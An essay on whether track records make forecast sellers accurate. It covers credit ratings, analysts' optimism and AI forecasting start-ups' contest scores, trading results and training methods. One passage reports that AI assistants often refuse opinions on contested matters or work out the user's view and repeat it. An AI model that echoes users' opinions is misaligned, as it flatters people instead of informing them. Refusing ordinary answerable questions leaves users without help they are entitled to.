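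Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's also sell forecasts of default. They grade bonds from AAA (the safest) down, and for decades they have published how many bonds in each grade later defaulted. Those records gave investors reason to trust ratings of ordinary company bonds. By 2006 the agencies were giving the same grades to thousands of securities built from bundles of mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

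Silver reports that Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle slices of other debts, a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

The published records couldn't have exposed this error in time, because such securities were new and house prices had been rising. A few good years provided little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The defaults also shared a cause, falling national house prices, so a thousand securities provided little more evidence than a handful.

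Incentives were also a problem. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue securities had paid for most ratings, and an issuer that disliked one agency's view could approach another. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA portion than its own main model supported, which suited its paying customers. Securities with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

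The investors who used the ratings bore the losses, but many of them had reasons not to question them. Regulations let banks hold less capital against AAA securities, and some funds could buy only highly rated ones. A high rating was useful to these buyers even if the forecast behind it was poor. A fund manager who lost money on an AAA security could also say that everyone else had relied on the same rating.

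After the crisis, Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, and both agencies later paid large settlements. Issuers still pay for most ratings. Some evidence suggests that a rival with different customers can help. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of companies became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies.

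### What advances an analyst's career

Earnings forecasts by stock analysts at brokerage houses are among the easiest forecasts to score, because companies soon publish the actual figures. Databases record thousands of these forecasts under the analysts' names, so anyone with access can rank analysts by how accurately they forecast the same company's earnings for the same quarter.

*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used such a database to follow about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. It compared each analyst's forecasts with those of other analysts covering the same companies, then looked at who moved to a more prestigious house and who moved to a less prestigious one. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their colleagues had better careers.

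To see how both can be true, suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share. One analyst forecasts $0.95 and another $1.05. The forecasts are equally accurate, but the higher one is more useful to a brokerage house. A high forecast persuades clients to buy shares, which earns the house commissions. It also pleases the company's managers, who may choose the house to sell new shares to the public.

That business, called underwriting, allows a more direct test of the motive. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had underwritten, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same shift occurred across the industry during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Hong and Kubik didn't assign analysts to companies at random, so confident people might have had better careers for other reasons. But general confidence wouldn't readily explain why optimism helped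 careers more when the employer had underwritten the shares.

Many investors buy analysts' research mainly for things other than its forecasts. In surveys by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, fund managers have usually ranked an analyst's knowledge of the industry well above earnings estimates. They can adjust for an analyst's known optimism and still value an introduction to the company's managers. In 2003, ten large firms settled with US regulators for about $1.4 billion and were required to separate research from investment banking. Public scores had not been enough to remove the conflict of interest, so the regulators changed who could influence analysts' pay.

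### Which conditions made sellers careful

Four conditions might explain why scoring pushes some sellers to be accurate but not others: whoever pays for the forecasts bears the loss when they are bad, outcomes are frequent and known quickly, people can compare sellers publicly, and customers want accuracy more than reassurance or protection from blame.

| Forecast | Payer bears the loss | Quick, plentiful outcomes | Public comparisons | Bought for accuracy | What happened |
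|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rain forecasts | Partly, as taxpayers | Yes | Some | Mostly | Fairly good calibration |
| The Weather Channel's rain forecasts | No, advertisers pay | Yes | Few at the time | Partly | Small chances overstated |
| Epic's first sepsis model | No direct payment | Yes | Almost none before 2021 | Partly | Poor results, then a better model |
| Credit scores for loans that lenders keep | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | Regular checks against repayment |
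| Ratings of mortgage securities | No, issuers pay | No | Default records, but few relevant ones | Often not | Enormous underestimates of risk |
| Analysts' earnings forecasts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rewards for accuracy and for optimism |

Even when outcomes arrive quickly, somebody has to record the forecasts, compare them with the outcomes and be able to act on the result. Five of the six rows have quick outcomes, including the Weather Channel's, where the weather settled every forecast within days. For Epic's model, a published independent test took about three years to appear, although hospitals already held the data.

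Public comparison helps customers who can't run their own tests, but lenders manage without it because each has its own repayment records. Analysts face plenty of public comparison and still gain from optimistic forecasts. Publishing scores seems to help most when customers can switch sellers and have no other reason to stay.

The most important factor seems to be that whoever chooses the seller loses money when the forecasts are wrong. The public weather service is an exception, since its forecasters don't lose sales after a bad week, but professional pride, feedback and a long habit of checking may have the same effect. Hospitals are a partial exception. A missed case of sepsis harms the patient and can cost the hospital money, but a hospital that gets a model for free may not treat it as a purchase worth checking.

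Whether customers want accuracy is the hardest condition to test. Fund managers don't admit to buying forecasts as an excuse, so observers tend to infer the motive from the outcome they are trying to explain, which is circular. Regulations that reward simply having a rating or a warning system are better evidence, because anyone can read them before the forecasts fail.

Six rows are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially when the trades differ in so many other ways. Comparisons within one trade are more convincing because the forecasting problem stays much the same while the incentives change. Analysts' careers rewarded optimism more when underwriting was at stake, though the analysts used the same methods and faced the same quarterly outcomes. Lenders may have checked borrowers less at a credit score that made loans easier to sell. Standard & Poor's ratings improved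 where it had a rival paid by investors.

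## Who buys AI forecasts on their record, and what that leaves out

AI forecasting companies are finding their first customers among people who make or lose money quickly on a forecast. Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (The Straits Times, October 2026) that hedge funds are normally the first to buy, because they move fast when they think they can profit. Other buyers are harder to identify, and it is unclear how much any of them relied on a track record.

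### The companies and their customers

Mantic, a London company founded in 2024, adapts other developers' AI models for forecasting. It raised $25 million in September 2026, soon after coming second in the Metaculus Cup. FutureSearch sells forecasts to anyone who opens an account. Preseen was still a two-person company in July, and its product was in early access. We know of Cassi AI mainly from its leading entry on ForecastBench.

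Most reports of large customers come from the sellers or their investors. According to The Straits Times, Mantic supplies a big American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, but the article names neither the company nor a government department. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic declined to name its customers. A partner at the fund that led the investment said some companies and government agencies had already integrated the system into their work. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026), Aditya Agarwal, who led Preseen's first funding round, mentions trials, which aren't yet purchases, at a financial data company, an asset manager and some of the world's largest hedge funds, but doesn't name them.

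Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, paid FutureSearch $8 for his forecast about colds, and new users got $20 of free credit, enough for about four questions. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch's forecasts cost a few dollars each, so a customer can afford the hundreds needed to check whether they are any good.

The companies mostly cite contests as proof of quality. Agarwal lists Preseen's first place in a Metaculus contest for bots, its third place in the spring cup and its victory over people in Market Pulse, a finance contest. Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, also cited single forecasts. Early in the summer cup, Mantic gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, while the consensus was about 30%. Mantic's forecast earns a better Brier score, 0.36 instead of 0.49, but this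 is only one question, and the company chose it after knowing the result.

A contest victory is also weak evidence that a company has something its rivals lack. Jeffrey Liang, the hobbyist who built the winner of the summer cup, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The four start-ups he beat had raised more than $15 million between them.

### Trading profits as evidence

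Lasting trading profits require information that the market price lacks, which gives them one advantage over contest scores. A system can get a respectable score by copying the price, but it can't make money that way because its forecasts never differ from the price.

Trading profits don't require better forecasts than the market's overall. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system tested on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts gave better accuracy than the market alone. Such a system might make money on the questions where its forecast adds information the price lacks, and still be less accurate than the price on most of the others.

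According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the exchange Kalshi grew by 6%, or about 2% a month, between June and September 2026. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* had said that a return of 30% a year, or 2.2% a month, would be remarkable. But that article describes an earlier $100,000 portfolio, from February, which was simulated. The newspaper presents the later gain as real winnings, but a customer should ask to see the account.

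The February portfolio also shows how much a 6% gain can depend on luck. FutureSearch forecast 153 markets and took positions in 24 where it disagreed with the price. It could invest only about half of its $100,000 because so few contracts were on offer at good prices. It put $15,700 into four positions on the Texas Senate race. If Jasmine Crockett won the Democratic nomination and faced the Republican Ken Paxton, all four would pay off, for a gain of about $35,000 at the listed prices. If James Talarico won the nomination and faced Paxton, all four would lose everything. One state's primaries could therefore have moved the whole portfolio by anything from −16% to +35%. Unless FutureSearch spread its summer bets much more widely, a 6% gain in three months is weak evidence of skill.

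Profit also depends on how much a trader can buy. FutureSearch disagreed most with the market about whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February. It gave this a 45% chance, compared with the market's 6%. But it could buy only $60 worth of contracts, so the forecast could hardly affect the portfolio's return.

Preseen's other founder, Theo Summer, had the most spectacular result, turning $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. If market prices are fair, no trade has an expected gain, so a trader who starts with $35 will end with $35 on average. The chance of ending with $1.94 million is therefore at most 35/1,940,000, or about one in 55,000.

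That would be overwhelming evidence of skill if someone had picked Summer out before he started trading. But people heard of him because of the result, which the Hindustan Times calls the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million people had all gambled for such a fortune at fair prices, about 18 of them could have made it by luck alone. Hardly anyone gambles that relentlessly, so skill remains the more likely explanation, but the odds in its favor are far lower than 55,000 to one. A full list of his trades would help settle the question, because sixteen successful all-or-nothing bets would be enough to turn $35 into that sum, and they would be much less convincing evidence of skill than thousands of small ones.

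Even if the profit came entirely from skill, it may not be a good guide to what Preseen's customers will get. Agarwal writes that Summer made the money before the company existed. When Alexander asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, Summer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Alexander thinks part of the advantage is diligence, since an AI can check hundreds of markets for mistakes every week while a person has time for only a few. That is valuable to a hedge fund, but the manufacturer wants a good forecast for every shipment, including those with no mispriced contract to exploit.

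### Training on what happened

A developer can also use scores to improve its product. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, Mantic describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" The answers were already known, but the events had happened after the model's original training data ended.

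For each question, research agents collected material for the model to read. The model then produced eight forecasts, each with its own reasoning, and a program rewarded each forecast according to its Brier score. The training made the kinds of reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the kinds behind the worse ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model should learn habits that improve its forecasts in general.

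Mantic tested the trained model on unseen questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest, using a logarithmic scale on which always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only three points instead of seven.

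The developer ran this test itself, and the results appeared on the website of a company that sold it the training service and later invested in it. The training period also overlapped with the test period. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were not in the training data, but the model could have learned something about that period from the outcomes of related training questions.

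Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The right forecast is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, the reward is highest for a forecast of 100%. Levy therefore trained a very small model to match the market prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, which worked better than his attempts to train on outcomes. The model's forecasts ended up closer to those prices than those of the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. A model trained this way could imitate the market at low cost, but matching prices can't show that its forecasts would be any better when the market is wrong.

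Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) gives a simulated example in which an overconfident forecast beats a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scores much better on average. Mantic made the reward less noisy by basing part of it on the outcome and part on a reference forecast from a group of leading models. But if those models all make the same mistake, the model being trained may learn it too.

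Good questions are also scarce. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. Mantic removed duplicates, trivial questions, and questions about sport, weather and cryptocurrency prices, which left only about 3,900, so it had AI systems write 45,000 more from the news. On 200 numerical questions kept out of training, the new system was roughly as accurate as a leading general model, Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost.

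By the developer's account, training on outcomes has so far made a cheaper model about as good as the leading general ones. Companies that sell ordinary assistants may not need such training to compete. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that ordinary assistants were 9 to 12 months behind specialised forecasters, most of which came from small start-ups. He expected the large developers to copy these forecasters. The two kinds of product are already merging. FutureSearch offers its forecaster as a tool that customers can use inside Claude, and in its example, 55 forecasts took just under ten minutes.

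### When the product changes faster than the record

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top model on its index of general capabilities typically kept the lead for about seven weeks. In that time the manufacturer receives 700 shipments, which give it the equivalent of only about 190 independent forecasts. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.03 between two systems' Brier scores, but not the difference of 0.017 that researchers had equated with a year of AI progress on ForecastBench. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 23 weeks, and the top model might change three times in that period.

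A buyer therefore needs to know exactly which system produced a record. The forecast that FutureSearch used for trading was the median of several runs of Gemini and Claude Opus, so its record depends on models that Google and Anthropic can replace. FutureSearch's own research steps and instructions may survive such a change. In the eight months between its two articles, Mantic switched to a different base model and trained it to do its own research, which other agents had done before. The system behind Mantic's March record therefore shares few parts with the one in the other article, though the maker is the same and the purpose is similar.

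Contest results suggest that both the model and the method matter. According to Alexander, Metaculus once estimated that a good forecasting program was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If so, a newer model could make up for an older method. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) helps separate the two effects by giving every major model the same fixed instructions. A buyer can use its results to see how much a new model improves on the last one, but they don't cover the seller's own research tools.

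After an upgrade, the manufacturer can learn something without waiting for outcomes by giving both versions the same open questions and comparing their answers. The square root of a Brier score is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between forecasts and outcomes. If the new forecasts differ from the old ones by a typical distance *d*, this can't move them more than *d* closer to the outcomes or further away. If the old version would have scored *B*, the new score must lie between

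(√*B* − *d*)² and (√*B* + *d*)².

For an old score of 0.15, the limits are:

| Typical change in the forecasts | Best possible new score | Worst possible new score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0.135 | 0.166 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.114 | 0.191 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.083 | 0.237 |

If the forecasts hardly change, most of the old record still applies, as long as the questions are of the same kind. If they change by ten points, the new version could be excellent or barely better than always forecasting 50%, so the manufacturer should keep the old version running while it collects outcomes for the new one. The manufacturer can do this only if its contract requires the seller to keep the old version available.

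A company that sells AI forecasts also has a record of past upgrades. If its last three upgrades all improved its customers' scores, that is weak evidence that the fourth will too, because three improvements in a row would happen one time in eight even if each upgrade were equally likely to help or hurt.

A contract could make the seller responsible for the system's score, whichever model it uses. For example, the manufacturer might pay a fixed fee plus $10,000 for every 0.01 by which the system's Brier score is better than the dispatcher's, and deduct the same amount for every 0.01 by which it is worse. The seller then has to test each upgrade carefully, because it will lose money if the new version is worse. An insurer could lower its premium for a factory that buys backups on the advice of a system with a good audited record, provided the insurer would lose money if that record were misleading.

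### Who pays for the checking

Suppose a public leaderboard would be worth $20,000 a year to each of 100 buyers and would cost $500,000 a year to run. Together they would gain $2 million, but no single buyer would spend $500,000 to gain $20,000. If 25 paid $20,000 each, the leaderboard could run, and the other 75 could read it free. Everyone would rather be one of the 75. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it may leave the buyers with no leaderboard.

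Sellers have a reason to pay for evaluation, because a good result attracts customers and investors. Agarwal emphasizes that other people keep Preseen's scores, which makes them more believable than if Preseen calculated them itself. But an evaluator whose income comes from the companies it ranks has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. Grants, public money and membership fees from buyers avoid that conflict, although an evaluator that relies on a single donor can lose its funding at any time.

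Hedge funds are the customers best able to check AI forecasts, but they have the least reason to share their results. A fund that finds an unusually good forecaster can profit from its advice only until other traders use it too, so publishing the forecaster's score would cost the fund money. As a result, the earliest and most demanding customers may produce few scores that anyone else can use.

The manufacturer's audit is easier to fund because the manufacturer gets most of the benefit. A rival would learn something from the results but would still have to test the system on its own carriers and routes. A person who asks three questions a week has to rely on someone else's leaderboard, which may not include any questions like theirs.

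### Could a good record give an AI the right to opinions?

Alexander suggests that forecasting could become "the opinion layer of AI". AI assistants usually avoid giving opinions on contested matters. He writes that at best an assistant will say it has none, and at worst it will work out the user's opinion and repeat it. Companies have good reason to be cautious, since customers object to any sign of political bias. But he expects that as people leave more of their thinking to AI, systems will have to hold some beliefs on these matters. If no one plans for this, those beliefs could be whatever the developer, the government or an angry public prefers.

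A forecasting record is a more neutral basis for choosing a method. A developer could pick the method that best predicts events whose outcomes are known, whatever its political leaning, and then use it to forecast the events that people argue about. A system that always predicted failure for one party's policies would lose points whenever they succeeded. If a user asked how to vote, the system would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, including the chance of a recession, and leave the user to decide which was better. If two companies' systems disagreed, people could look at the price on a prediction market where both had traded.

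This is a good argument for letting AI answer more questions than it does now. Many political disputes are partly about what will happen, and a calibrated forecast of a 30% chance of recession is more useful than a refusal to answer. Users would still have to trust the choice of questions, and they could miss a rare bias if the average score was good. But they would have some evidence, which a developer's assurance of neutrality doesn't provide.

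Alexander is less sure how far to trust the record for long-term or very strange events, such as the effects of mass immigration over many decades. He asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters are not good at this kind of question, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview.

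His reply is defensible, because AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But anyone can say the same about a forecast they don't like. It would be better to state which subjects and time spans the record covers before seeing the number. Even if the 1% forecast were correct, it wouldn't show that the movement had wasted its money. Someone who thinks the treaty could prevent a catastrophe might happily pay to raise its chance from 1% to 2%, and no forecasting score can measure what that increase is worth.

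### Why buyers may not care

Sceptics doubt that buyers would act on accuracy even if they could see it. Agarwal, who stands to gain if buyers do act on it, writes that almost no large institution tracks the accuracy of the forecasts it relies on. Alexander notices that clever people with excellent AI on their phones, some of whom build or invest in AI, still post claims that a quick check would disprove. He doubts that AI superforecasters will change this soon, but he hopes that several years of accurate forecasts might slowly build trust.

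Some of this neglect is reasonable. Telling the Future argues that decision makers often don't know what to do with the probability of one outcome. They also need to know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. On this view, AI's main benefit is answering such follow-up questions cheaply.

Mantic has shown what that might look like. Its newer system made 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings per share for the large American companies in the S&P 500. It made each forecast twice for each of 50 political and economic scenarios, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't. An investor could use the difference to see which companies a new war or tariff would hurt. But only one forecast in each pair can ever resolve, so at most half of the 100,000 can be checked, and nobody can check the difference, which the investor wants most. Buyers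 who ask for more useful advice may therefore get advice that is harder to check against a track record.

The sceptics go too far if they say that no personal advice can be checked. Although personal questions seem even harder to score, a seller may answer the same one for many people. Alexander imagines someone asking an AI "should I marry this person?" The AI reads the couple's messages and says they have an 85% chance of divorcing within five years. The couple can't check that number, but the company that sells it could check the AI's calibration if 10,000 couples agreed to report what happened to them.

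Their objection is stronger where people disagree about values. Suppose the manufacturer is considering closing a factory with 200 workers. An AI system gives an 80% chance that closing it will save at least $2 million a year, and a 60% chance that half the workers will still be unemployed a year later. Over many closures, an evaluator could check both kinds of forecast. Two directors could accept both numbers and still vote differently, because one cares more about the shareholders and the other about the town. If the system recommends closing the factory, it has also weighed the money against the jobs, and its track record doesn't measure how well it does that.
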